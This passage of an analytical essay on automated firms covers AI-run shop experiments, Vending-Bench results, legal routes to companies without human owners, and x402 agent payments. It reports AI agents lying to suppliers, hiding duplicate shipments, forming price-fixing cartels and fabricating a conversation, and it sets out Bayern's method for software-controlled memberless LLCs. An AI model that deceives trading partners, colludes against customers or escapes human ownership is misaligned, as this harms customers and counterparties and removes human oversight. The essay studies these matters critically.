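The fast traders could still have contributed to the crash without changing their trading pattern, because selling within seconds is harmless when there are plenty of other buyers but harmful when there are almost none. If anything, the finding makes the crash a better example of the problem Critch describes, since the programs didn't have to malfunction or change their behaviour to do damage.

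Menkveld and Yueshen, in *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets* (2019), instead blame a breakdown of arbitrage, which is buying where a price is low and selling where it is high. Arbitrage normally lets a seller in one market reach buyers in all the others. Without it, the fund depended on the few buyers in the E-mini and got a terrible price. INSEAD Knowledge describes a similar pattern in shares, where the stocks whose prices first diverged between exchanges were also the first to crash. Madhavan (2012), in *Exchange Traded Funds, Market Structure and the Flash Crash*, also found that the splitting of trade among many exchanges helps explain the most extreme price moves.

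Euromoney's *Securities trading* reported that some people in the industry also doubted the official story, under a headline suggesting that the hot potato might be a red herring. But the explanations fit together fairly well. If arbitrageurs stopped bringing in outside buyers, the fast traders had nobody to sell to except each other. There is reasonably good evidence that the fast traders amplified the fall, but only weak evidence that they would have caused one without the fund's order.

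### Gross and net trade

The fourteen seconds of hot potato suggest a way to measure trade that goes nowhere. *Gross trade* is everything a group of traders buys and sells. *Net trade* is the change in what the group holds at the end. The *gross-to-net ratio* divides one by the other:

$$\frac{\text{gross trade}}{\text{net trade}} = \frac{27{,}000}{200} = 135$$

The fund, which only sold, had a ratio of 1. For the fast traders, 135 contracts changed hands for every one they kept.

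A high ratio of gross to net trade isn't suspicious by itself. A grocer who buys 1,000 loaves and sells 998 has a gross trade of 1,998, a net trade of 2 and a ratio of 999, yet the bread feeds people. Anyone who buys in order to resell will have a high ratio. High-frequency traders are normally useful because they let people sell immediately when there is no long-term buyer. The ratio also depends on the period measured. Traders who sell everything before the market closes have a net trade of zero for the day, so their ratio is infinite.

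A second count, the number of trades with both sides inside the group, distinguishes the grocer from the hot potato. The grocer trades only with bakers and customers, who are outside the group. But if a contract passes from the fund through ten fast traders to a pension fund that keeps it, nine of the eleven trades are inside the group. The two counts are more informative together than alone, and they would work equally well for payments between programs, such as those on the payment protocol x402, where money can return to the account that sent it. But they require records of who traded with whom, which the public doesn't have for the E-mini. Even Kirilenko and colleagues lost access when the CFTC closed the data to academics after their first results came out.

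The ratio is based on trades, so it would have missed the fly book, which nobody is known to have bought at those prices.

### Why neither loop could last

The lack of buyers didn't slow the rise in the fly book's price because neither program checked whether anything sold. Alexander, on Slate Star Codex, calls the case an accidental stable loop, and it was stable in the sense that nothing inside it would have ended it. Unlike the steel and robot companies in his other example, which can end each round with more steel and more robots than they started with, the booksellers produced nothing and had at most the same single copy after each round.

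The loop between fast traders couldn't have supported itself either. When two of them trade with each other, one's gain is the other's loss, and both pay fees to the exchange, so a group that traded only internally would slowly run out of money. These firms depend on outsiders such as the mutual fund, who pay a little extra to trade immediately. In the terms used for Alexander's two companies, such a loop has a growth factor below one.

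Both loops were also easy to interrupt. Every E-mini trade passed through one exchange's computers, and both book prices were listed on one company's website, so the exchange or the company could stop the loop without asking the programs' owners. People could also tell that something was wrong, because the book's prices were absurd compared with $35.54 for a used copy, and the E-mini's price was absurd compared with its price a few minutes earlier.

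A loop of automated firms might give no such signal. With the earlier figures for steel and robots, the two companies can grow by 11.8% each period while the price of a robot stays at about 4.47 tonnes of steel. That steady price would never trigger a price ceiling or a trading pause. Stopping the loop would also be more disruptive than the five-second pause in E-mini trading if, by then, the firms were supplying people with food or electricity.

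## Shops run by AI and markets of AI agents: what the experiments found

The programs that priced the fly book each followed one rule that a person had chosen. An automated firm would need software that can choose what to sell, find suppliers, answer complaints and keep the firm solvent. Since 2025, Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, and Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI safety partly by letting AI agents run businesses, have put agents in charge of real shops. The agents have become noticeably better at the job, but none of the shops could have run for a week without people.

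### A fridge in the lunchroom

In Anthropic's *Project Vend*, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in early 2025. The shop was a small refrigerator with baskets on top and an iPad for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, had instructions to make a profit and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It could search the web, keep notes, change prices and talk to customers on Slack, a workplace messaging service. Its emails went only to Andon Labs, which played the wholesalers without telling Claudius. Andon Labs' staff also restocked the shop for an hourly fee.

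Claudius found suppliers for unusual requests, such as a Dutch chocolate milk, and refused orders for harmful goods, but it lost money. A customer offered $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru (a Scottish soft drink), which cost $15 online, and Claudius replied only that it would keep the request in mind. For a while it told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. It sold Coke Zero for $3 next to a staff fridge where it was free, and kept that price after a customer pointed this out.

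Claudius lost the most money on tungsten cubes. An employee asked for one as a joke, others wanted one too, and Claudius bought a large stock and priced it below cost. Employees also talked it into discounts. It gave Anthropic staff 25% off, although they made up nearly all of its customers. When one of them questioned this, Claudius announced that it would abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

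Claudius neglected the owner's profit to please the customers, which is almost the opposite of how the firms in Critch's production web went wrong. Anthropic suspected that Claude's training as a helpful assistant made it too willing to say yes.

On 31 March, Claudius made up a conversation with a nonexistent Andon Labs employee. The next morning it promised to deliver orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Anthropic doesn't know what caused this, but warned that if many businesses used agents built on similar models, the agents could go wrong for similar reasons and the effects could cascade. The ten battery companies that all stopped reviewing their software ran a similar risk.

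### A manager, a checklist and some onions

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the second phase, in which the company switched to newer versions of Claude and gave Claudius customer records, a stock list showing what each item had cost, a web browser, and payment links to collect money before ordering. The business expanded to four machines in San Francisco, New York and London, and loss-making weeks became rare.

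Claudius also got an AI chief executive named Seymour Cash, which set sales targets and whose approval was required for financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. Cash rejected more than a hundred requests to treat customers leniently, but approved about eight times as many. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, which give up the whole price of an item, while a discount gives up only part. In one message, it reported revenue of $2,649.20 against a target of $15,000 and calculated the gap as $12,287.25, which is $63.55 too low. On some nights the two agents chatted until morning about "eternal transcendence".

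Anthropic concluded that the shop may have become profitable despite its AI chief executive. The chief executive and the agent running the shop used the same model, so they shared many blind spots. This is a small practical example of a problem Catalini and colleagues described in theory, that AI is a poor check on similar AI.

A checklist helped more. It required Claudius to research a new product's price and delivery time before quoting them, which made its prices higher and its waiting times longer but more realistic. A third agent, which designed T-shirts and other branded goods, also did well, probably because its job was clearly separate. It's hard to say how much each change contributed, because Anthropic kept changing the models, tools and instructions, and customers had also grown tired of pestering Claudius for discounts.

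People still caught mistakes that neither agent noticed, and in two cases the law constrained the business only because someone nearby happened to know it. An engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and both agents were ready to go ahead until another employee told them that a 1958 US law bans onion futures. When someone reported shoplifting, Claudius offered that person a job as a security guard at $10 an hour, although it had no authority to hire anyone and the pay was below California's minimum wage.

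The customers in these tests were mostly Anthropic employees, who were mischievous but had some interest in seeing the shop work. Journalists at the *Wall Street Journal* were harder on their newsroom's kiosk, which also had an AI shopkeeper and an AI chief executive, and started with $1,000. According to Futurism, the kiosk ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ended in financial ruin.

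Even in the profitable phase, Claudius could not pay for anything itself, because Anthropic wanted a person to approve every purchase. People also delivered the goods and filled the shelves.

### One simulated year

A real shop takes months to produce one result, so Andon Labs also tests agents in a simulation. *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025) gave AI models a simulated vending machine to run. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3-mini made a profit in most runs, but every model failed in some. A model would misread a delivery schedule or forget an order, then go into a "meltdown" from which it rarely recovered. These failures had no clear connection to when a model's working memory filled up, so more memory alone probably wouldn't have prevented them.

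Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* is a harder version of the original Vending-Bench. The agent starts with $500 and has one simulated year to make as much money as it can. It pays $2 a day for the vending machine's location, and the run ends early if it fails to pay the fee for more than ten days in a row. Some suppliers try to cheat it or go out of business, deliveries arrive late, and unhappy customers demand refunds. The score is the bank balance at the end.

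In Vending-Bench Arena, the competitive version, several agents run machines at the same location. They may trade or cooperate, but each gets its own score. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gives the following average balances from six solo runs per model and four games between the three newest models.

| Model | Running alone | Competing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | did not play |
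| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | did not play |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 |

Scores have risen fast. Grok 4.3, an earlier version of Grok 4.7, finished its year with $35. But newer models don't always earn more. Opus 5.5, for example, earned less than Opus 5. Competition reduced GPT-6 Sol's balance by 27% and Opus 5.5's by 12%.

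The best agents are still far behind a capable person. *Vending-Bench 2*, a page by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, cites Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000 in the year. GPT-6 Astra made about a quarter of that. Record scores have risen by $822 a month, according to a straight line fitted by Andon Labs. At that rate, an agent would reach $63,000 in a little under five years, although AI progress has often not followed straight lines.

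The agents are cheap to run in the simulation. A year costs $104 in AI fees with GPT-6 Sol and $810 with GPT-6 Astra.

### When agents bargain and compete

Some of the money came from cheating. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or if its reasoning shows it made the number up. By this standard, Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 all lied to suppliers. In one run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda and asked its supplier for a discount, but the supplier refused. It then told a second supplier that it was already paying the discounted prices, and the second supplier matched them. GPT-6 Sol kept goods that nobody had charged it for. Grok 4.7 wrote in its notes that its policy was to hide duplicate shipments, and it refused most refunds.

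Lying may benefit the person an agent works for, at least until suppliers find out, but it harms the people on the other side of the deal. Andon Labs told the agents that only the bank balance counts, so an agent that lied to raise it was, in a narrow sense, following instructions. Critch worried about this sort of obedience. Christiano might answer that most business owners don't want their managers to commit fraud, even when they ask for profit.

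Agents also fixed prices with their competitors. Opus 5 proposed or joined a cartel in all six of its Arena games, and Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's internal business simulations. Fable 5 also planned to turn a rival into a wholesale customer so it could dictate the rival's prices.

These alliances weren't always stable. Reece (2026) quotes TechCrunch's account of a game in which GPT-5.6 Sol and two rivals were all buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle. Sol persuaded the others to agree on a minimum price of $2.15, then cut its own price to $2.14. That lowered its margin from 65 cents to 64 and made its bottles the cheapest at the location. Such cheating has always made cartels fragile, and customers benefit if it starts a price war.

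Christiano had asked why competing automated firms would favour one another. The cartels suggest that some would if it were profitable, at their customers' expense. But models behaved very differently in the same game. Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time, though its predecessor had colluded in every game. If one new version can make that much difference, competition doesn't force every agent to collude, and how companies train their models matters a lot. This is closer to Christiano's view than to Critch's.

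It is less clear whether honest agents earn less. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Opus 4.8 behaved better than the models before it but earned less. But GPT-6 Astra never lied and has the highest score.

In Vending-Bench, agents sell to simulated shoppers, whereas in *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a simulated market built by Bansal, Hua and colleagues at Microsoft, some agents shop for people and others represent competing businesses. The shoppers' agents could get their customers close to the best possible result, but only when the market's search function worked ideally. Results worsened sharply as the market grew. All the models tended to accept the first offer they received, so replying quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times as much advantage as offering a better product.

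The firms in Critch's production web also prefer fast partners, but in the Microsoft market this preference was a bias that hurt the customers the agents were shopping for. A family restaurant that takes an hour to answer would lose nearly every order to an automated one that replies in a second, even if the family restaurant had better food. A bias like this could push human-run businesses out of a market without making the market any more efficient. The market's designers could correct it fairly easily, for instance by making agents wait for several offers.

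### A store and a café

In 2026 Andon Labs moved from office fridges to a street shop, signing a three-year lease in San Francisco's Cow Hollow district. It gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a company card and instructions to open a store and make a profit. Luna, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, designed the brand, chose the stock, set the prices and opening hours, commissioned a mural and picked the staff, according to *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026). Luna watches the store, Andon Market, through security cameras and deals with people by email and phone.

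The store opened in April. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) reported that by September, $60,000 of the money was left and revenue was far below the cost of running the AI. It quotes a reporter from SFGate, a local news site, who found no other customers on a sunny weekday afternoon and compared the stock to joke Christmas presents. Although a human clerk was there, the reporter had to order a soda called Olipop from Luna over a telephone, and Luna replied that the store didn't sell lollipops.

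The clerk told the magazine *IEEE Spectrum* that it was almost as if he ran the store himself while an AI kept a checklist. Luna tracks deliveries and writes to suppliers. It also keeps asking him to pick up an electrical cover built into the floor, which it mistakes for a loose coaster. He still called it a "decent manager" because it is flexible when staff need time off.

In August, newspapers reported that Luna had fired a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but lost track of it, so it gave only warnings and extra training. Eventually Andon Labs told it to look up its own rules and consider whether the worker was still suitable. Luna recommended dismissal, and people at the lab reviewed and carried out the recommendation. A co-founder said that a human boss would probably have acted much sooner. All the staff are legally employees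 of Andon Labs, with guaranteed pay, so that nobody's livelihood depends on an AI's judgement alone.

Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm in the same month as the store. An agent called Mona, running on Google's Gemini, had a budget of about $21,000. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, reports that Mona arranged the electricity and internet, advertised for staff, got a permit for outdoor seating and opened accounts with bakeries and other wholesalers. Human baristas make and serve everything.

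Mona was worse at the daily routine. It bought 3,000 rubber gloves, 6,000 napkins and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. Some days it ordered too much bread, and other days it ordered too late, so the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. Andon Labs attributed these mistakes to Mona forgetting old orders once they dropped out of its working memory. After about four weeks, the café had spent more than $16,000 and sold $5,700 worth of food and drink.

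Some of that spending was for setting up, so the early losses are weaker evidence than the later figures. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that by November the café made fewer than ten sales on most days, and on many days the AI alone cost as much as the café took in.

The café and the store both have too few customers. The falling price of AI wouldn't be enough to save the café. If nine customers spend $8 each, it takes in $72, which wouldn't pay a barista for a day even if the AI were free. In the simulation, a machine will get buyers if it has the right drinks at the right price, but a real shop has to give people a reason to walk in.

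### Companies sold as having no employees

In September 2026 Andon Labs opened Pion, the platform behind its shops, to other people. It advertises Pion as an agent that can run any company "fully autonomously", with access to email, phone, banking and a web browser. Pion is still a research preview with a waiting list. Andon Labs' own businesses give some idea of what "fully autonomously" means in practice.

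| Business | What people did | Who the customers were | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Vend, first phase | Restocked the fridge and acted as wholesalers | Anthropic staff | Lost money |
| Project Vend, second phase | Approved purchases, delivered goods, corrected mistakes | Mostly Anthropic staff | Profitable in most weeks |
| Andon Market | Served in the store, reviewed and carried out the dismissal | Passers-by | $100,000 down to $60,000 in five months |
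| Stockholm café | Made and served the food and drink | Café guests | Fewer than ten sales on most days |

All five human links remained. People did the physical work and bought the goods. Andon Labs supplied the money for the store and café and owned what the money bought, so people were also the savers and owners. People made the rules too. The lab's staff could overrule the agents at any time, and public law covered the leases, permits and wages.

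The store may not be a serious attempt at retail. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for it except as marketing for Andon Labs. If that's right, its losses are weaker evidence of how well an AI could run a shop that had to make a profit. The lab presents the store as research, and it could serve both purposes.

Some start-ups claim to run a thousand or more companies without employees. The count alone is weak evidence of how much business these companies do, because software can register a web address and put up a sales page in minutes. A thousand companies that each sold $20 worth of goods a month would together take in $240,000 a year, less than many single restaurants. If most of a start-up's income comes from subscriptions paid by hopeful founders, the founders' companies may be selling almost nothing. And if the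 founders choose the business idea and can shut the company down, people are still directing it.

### Better at tasks than at running a business

AI is improving at individual pieces of work much faster than one might guess from the shops. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, measures how often agents do at least as well as a human professional on freelance projects that clients had paid for. The best agent at that time scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% at high effort, about twice the score of Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra.

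A sixteenfold rise in about a year is strong evidence that AI could soon do much of the work people now do on a computer, but weaker evidence that it could soon run a company, where one job depends on another. If a business needed five such projects in a row and each had an independent 41.3% chance of success, all five would succeed only about 1% of the time. At 90% each, the figure would be 59%. A real company's odds are better because it can redo bad work, but somebody or something has to notice that the work is bad.

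Other tests also suggest a gap between tasks and whole jobs. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the organisation's standard for an employee, not even the two that lead its general index of AI ability. Success in one test also doesn't guarantee success in another. Claude Fable 5.1, the version before 5.2, ended its year of simulated vending with only $5,422. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, quotes the business professor Ethan Mollick, who calls Fable 5.2 "jagged AGI", meaning roughly that it is brilliant at some things and surprisingly poor at others.

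Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026) that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change than on what AI can do. They expect AI's abilities to keep growing quickly, but see a widening gap between tasks whose results are easy to verify and open-ended ones. Project Vend fits this view well, since a checklist and a clear division of roles helped the shop, while an extra layer of AI management did little.

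But their argument is stronger for existing companies than for new ones. A bank has to retrain its staff and rewrite its procedures before it can hand much over to AI. A company that starts out automated has no staff to retrain, and in Critch's story such companies take business from the slower ones. The store and the café started out automated, but so far they don't threaten other businesses. They still need people for physical work and, more importantly, they have to guess what people will want, which is a very open-ended task.

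Selling to other automated firms might be easier than selling to people. A software agent that buys computer code or machine parts can state exactly what it needs and test what it receives, so the seller doesn't need good taste or a pleasant shop. If AI keeps improving fastest at work that a computer can check, automated firms may become good at supplying each other well before they become good at running a café. None of the shops tested this, because all of them sold to people.

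## Companies without human owners: what the law allows

Andon Labs owns the store and the café that its AI agents run, so any profit would go to people, and those people could close either business. Ownership could also tie a whole economy to people, as long as every chain of shareholders ends with people. Alexander's idea of people as stockholders of last resort and Christiano's objection to the production web both depend on that condition. A company without human owners would have no shareholders to pay or obey, and US law may already allow such a company.

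### A company with no members

In *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (2019), the law professor Shawn Bayern explains a method he first proposed in 2014. It uses the limited liability company (LLC), a common American type of business whose owners, called members, don't have to pay its debts. Members run an LLC under an operating agreement, a private contract they can write largely as they like.

Suppose a programmer has software that buys unused cloud storage and resells it. The programmer forms an LLC as its only member and has the company adopt an operating agreement under which it does whatever the software decides. The programmer then transfers the computer running the software, and any intellectual property in the software, to the company and withdraws as a member. The LLC now has no members, but the operating agreement still gives legal force to the software's decisions.

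The software controls the company, and the company is the legal person that can own property, sign contracts, sue and be sued. The software has no rights of its own. Bayern points out that the software needn't be intelligent, though the company would lose lawsuits by default if nobody answered them. The programmer could deal with this by hiring a lawyer on retainer before leaving.

The last step makes the company independent, because a founder who stayed on as sole member could normally rewrite the agreement at any time and take the money.

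### Would a court dissolve it?

Matthew Scherer, the main critic of the method, argues that an LLC can't exist after its last member leaves. New York's statute, for example, defines an LLC as an organisation "of one or more persons". Bayern replies that the same statute lets an LLC survive for a time without members in some situations, so the definition can't settle the question. Virginia lets people form an LLC with no members and sets no default time limit for finding one.

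Many states base their statutes on a model law under which an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without members. According to Bayern, this is a default rule that the operating agreement can change. A dissolved company also continues to exist while it settles debts and sells assets, which can take years, and it can still go to court during that time.

Scherer also thinks judges would reject the idea as absurd. Bayern responds by imagining a robot whose LLC buys a house for $350,000. Eight months later, when the house is worth $390,000, the neighbours find out that a robot controls the LLC. Bayern asks what a court would achieve by intervening, since nobody has lost anything and it would be strange to let the seller keep the money and take back the house.

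The story is a good argument against undoing past sales, but a court could let the sale stand and still order the company to close. The 90-day rule is also a weak basis for a permanent company, because its drafters may well have meant it as time to find a new member. Bayern is only predicting how courts would rule. But he needs only one state to agree, because other states generally apply the law of the state where a company was formed to its internal affairs.

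### Owners who exist only on paper

A founder can avoid the dispute over memberless LLCs by forming two LLCs, making each a member of the other, and then leaving both. Each company then has an owner, as the statute requires, but no human owns either one. LoPucki (2018), in *Algorithmic Entities*, doubts that the New York statute and the model law allow LLCs without members, but accepts that this arrangement would work.

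Ordinary corporations have a safeguard against circular ownership. Under Delaware law, if one corporation holds a majority of another's voting shares, the second can't vote any shares it holds in the first. In the earlier example, two companies each owned 90% of the other. If both were Delaware corporations, neither could vote its 90%, and the people with the remaining 10% would control both. LLC statutes typically have no such rule.

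Human members can also be powerless. Bayern imagines an LLC with 1,000 members, chosen largely at random and paid a small sum to join. Any new decision needs the agreement of 990 of them, and the founder pays twenty members to promise that they will always vote no, though eleven would be enough. A simpler version needs only four people who like the project and agree that nobody may interfere with the software unless all four consent.

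Charities and foundations are a more familiar example of organisations without owners. LoPucki notes that a nonprofit corporation may have no shareholders or members, in which case its board chooses its own successors. These boards are still made up of people.

A decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), like those in version 1d of Critch's story, has its rules in code on a blockchain, a shared record that many computers keep. The code can pay a supplier after each delivery without a manager's approval. People usually hold digital tokens that let them vote on changes, so most DAOs have something like owners, but software can hold tokens too.

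*Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) reports that several states have passed laws recognising businesses governed by blockchain software. Wyoming's 2021 law lets a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO) register as an LLC and choose to have an algorithm manage it, provided the code can still be changed. Registration makes the DAO a legal person that can rent an office or sue a supplier, which code alone can't do.

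### LoPucki's warning

LoPucki calls a company under the sole control of software an *algorithmic entity*. The software must make the decisions without human participation, and its creator must no longer be able to modify it. Andon Labs' shops don't meet this definition, because the lab can overrule its agents.

He expects algorithmic entities to do best in crime, since police can't jail software, and software can copy itself and hide behind an anonymous company. He also suggests that a terrorist might create one to raise money, and that a donor might create one because they trust it more than a charity's trustees to carry out their instructions after they die. The entity could also pay its profits to its founder, so a person would still benefit even though the company had no owner.

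Cost is no longer much of an obstacle. In 2018, LoPucki thought a computer able to run a complex business might cost $500,000 to $1 million. AI agents now run Andon Labs' simulated vending business, a simple one, for a small fraction of that.

His broader concern is that governments compete to register companies. A company can form in one place and do business almost anywhere, so strict rules mostly send founders elsewhere. Company registrations brought in more than a quarter of Delaware's revenue in 2005. The countries in Critch's version 1c loosen their rules for a similar reason, but governments already compete for registrations today.

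Registers of *beneficial owners*, the people who ultimately own or control a company, would be the obvious way to find companies that have none. LoPucki reports that the United States and 36 other countries had agreed that authorities should be able to get this information, but a bill to collect it had been pending in Congress for nine years. Congress passed such a law in 2021, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States, which would include every LLC in Bayern's scheme. Even a complete register would depend on honest answers, and Bayern points out that a founder could give a false name.

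### Delaware's AI company

Delaware is the legal home of nearly 2.3 million businesses, including more than two-thirds of the Fortune 500. Its officials are considering a new type of business that an AI agent would manage, called an artificial intelligence company (AIC). A draft bill, the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), dates from June, but nobody had introduced it in the legislature by 19 November, according to Quinn.

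Under the draft, an AIC must have exactly one member and must close if it has none. That member can't be another AIC. The member can read all the company's records, dissolve it at any time, and take out profits as long as enough capital remains. Applicants must also be able to shut the agent down.

The June draft of the bill lets only an AIC's member sue to enforce the company's rights. If that rule stays in the bill, an AIC whose member had lost interest couldn't take a customer to court for an unpaid bill. Spotlight Delaware, however, reports that an AIC's agent could file lawsuits, and quotes the bill's main drafter as saying that an AIC could do anything a company can do.

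The draft has weaker rules on who owns or controls the member. During the trial period, only companies, trusts and similar bodies can apply to have an AIC, though each must name an individual as its contact. The wording doesn't stop an AIC from owning an ordinary LLC that owns a second AIC. The committee that approves applicants could refuse such a chain, but the public might never learn of one, because the records that participants submit would be confidential.

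Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026), in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, argue that a ban on AI-run companies would fail and drive the business offshore. They propose instead a 30-month pilot in which injured parties would have a funded company to sue. Both have a stake in the plan. Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State and would chair the committee, and John Nay runs Norm Ai, which leads the partnership developing the rules. James Comer, chair of the US House Oversight Committee, asked Delaware's governor for documents about the plan on 26 October, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026).

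AI agents can't easily form companies by themselves. Government Technology reports that Patibanda-Sanchez told a state commission an agent could perhaps raise money or buy companies, but probably couldn't start an LLC because of the "human touches" in Delaware's rules. Those rules wouldn't prevent Bayern's method, in which a person files the paperwork to form the LLC and then leaves it. The best-known businesses run by agents, such as Andon Market, have ordinary owners. But operating agreements are private, so an LLC with no members could exist without the public knowing.

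### Bills against AI personhood

Other states are moving in the opposite direction. A proposed Kentucky law would deny AI legal personhood and stop people from using AI to avoid criminal liability (James, 2026, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*). Utah passed a law in 2024 against recognising AI as a legal person. An Ohio bill of 2025 would go further by barring AI from owning property or serving as a company's director or manager.

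A law that only denies AI personhood wouldn't affect a memberless LLC, because the LLC itself is the legal person. A ban on AI managers would matter more, though a company could form in another state and still do business in Ohio.

In *The Rights Monster*, Hoel and Aguirre (2026) argue that today's AI is unlikely to be conscious and that making it a legal person would be disastrous. They recommend registration and control by natural persons, among other things. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes an "Algorithmic Corporation" that AI would run and people would own, partly so that courts can trace an agent's actions to somebody responsible. The two papers differ over how much legal standing an AI-run company should have, but both call for people to own or control it.

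### How much a loop needs this

A self-sustaining loop doesn't need ownerless companies as long as its owners reinvest the profits. Suppose two automated firms, one with no owner and one whose owner takes no money out, each start with $1 million, reinvest everything and grow by 11.8% a year. After twenty years, each is worth about $9.3 million and neither has distributed any profit. The ownerless firm has no owner who could demand the money. The other firm's owner still can, and if the firm obeys, Christiano's objection holds.

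Whether forgetful owners get paid depends largely on what the firm does when it hears nothing from them. Inattentive shareholders get their dividends today because directors declare them without waiting for each shareholder to ask. An automated firm would likewise keep paying an inattentive owner if its operating agreement required it to distribute half its profits each year, but not if it paid only on request. Delaware's draft lets either the agent or the member decide on a payout but doesn't require one, so an agent instructed to grow the firm could retain all the profits until the member noticed.

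Ownerless companies probably won't be common at first, because the founder has to give the money away. Investors who want a return have no reason to do that, which leaves mainly philanthropists, criminals and enthusiasts. But a few might eventually matter if they never paid anything out, as in the example of Alexander's automated charity. Governments could intervene long before then, since even a company without members is subject to taxes, lawsuits and orders to close.

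Owners who forget their companies are the more likely problem, because forgetting takes no effort and needs no legal device. Delaware's draft partly addresses this by ending a person's membership at death and requiring an AIC left without a member to close and pay its remaining assets to the member's side. But a trust or a company can remain a member indefinitely, and individuals could not apply during the trial.

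## Machine payments: how the protocols work and what the x402 record shows

Automated firms have to pay their suppliers, but banks and card companies built their systems for people, who make relatively few, relatively large payments. Software that buys data or computing power may make thousands of payments an hour, many of them for less than a cent. Since 2025, several companies have introduced payment systems for such software. One of these systems, x402, leaves a public record of every payment, and by mid-2026 that record was long enough to show whether machines had begun to trade with each other on any scale.

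### Why a card can't pay one cent

Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Web4 Agent Economy*, give a standard US fee for an online card payment as 2.9% of the price plus $0.30. A company that charged one cent for a piece of data would pay about 30 cents in fees. The fee is less than a tenth of the price only when the price is above $4.23. The seller also waits one to three business days for the money, which is a long time if the buyer is an unknown program that already has the data.

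Businesses usually get around the fee by combining small purchases into one bill. The customer opens an account, leaves a card number and pays monthly. This works well for regular customers, but not for software that needs one answer from a company it has never dealt with. Levine, in *The honest number behind AI agent payments*, gives the example of Firecrawl, which collects text from web pages for $0.01 a query. Firecrawl accepts cards, but with x402 an agent can buy a single query without an account or a subscription.

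Most x402 payments are about this size. FintecDaily's *1.38 亿笔链上支付之后，AI Agent 到底在买什么？* (2026) summarises figures from the analytics company Chainalysis showing that 87% of payments were between a hundredth of a cent and ten cents.

### An x402 purchase, step by step

The name x402 comes from "402 Payment Required", a reply code that the web's designers set aside in 1997 for sites that might want to charge visitors. It went almost unused because no payment system could handle very small payments. The cryptocurrency company Coinbase revived the code in May 2025.

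Suppose an agent is writing a travel guide and needs a weather forecast for Lisbon, which a weather service sells for one cent. The agent sends the service an ordinary web request. The service replies with code 402, the price, the tokens it accepts and the address to pay. The agent's digital wallet then signs an authorisation to move one cent to that address, and the agent repeats its request with the authorisation attached. The payment is usually in USDC, a *stablecoin*, which is a digital token designed to keep a fixed value, in this case one US dollar.

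A company called a *facilitator* checks the signature, submits the transfer to a blockchain (often Coinbase's network, Base), and pays the network's fee, known as gas. The agent gets its forecast without opening an account, and no person approves the purchase.

Each completed payment on the blockchain is a *settlement*. Anyone can look up which address paid which, how much and when. But the settlement doesn't show what the payment was for, who controls the two addresses, or whether the buyer received what they paid for.

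*Agentic Settlement Protocol* (2026) describes two variations. The buyer can authorise a maximum and let the seller charge for actual use, or make one deposit and sign a voucher for each request, so that the seller can cash many vouchers at once. Neither method holds the money back until the seller delivers. Basic payments also can't be reversed, so a seller has to send any refund as a separate payment. These limits hardly matter for a small purchase such as a one-cent forecast, but they would matter for a large one such as a truckload of steel.

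### Whose purpose, and whose budget?

An x402 payment for the forecast looks the same whether a travel publisher put $20 in the wallet or the wallet belongs to an automated firm that earned the $20 from another automated firm. Other systems do more to connect a payment to a purpose and a budget that a person has approved.

*Who's Actually Paying?* (Hodge, 2026) explains that Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) lets a seller verify that a user authorised an agent's purchase. AP2 records the permission in a signed *mandate*. If a user signs a mandate for running shoes costing up to $120, the seller can see that it covers a $90 pair but not a television. AP2 deals with permission and x402 with moving the money, so they aren't strictly rivals, and Google has built x402 into AP2.

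The Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP), from OpenAI and the payment company Stripe, connects AI assistants to shops so that people can buy things during a conversation. The shopper is present and approves both the purpose and the price of each purchase, which wouldn't suit an agent that makes many purchases while its owner is away.

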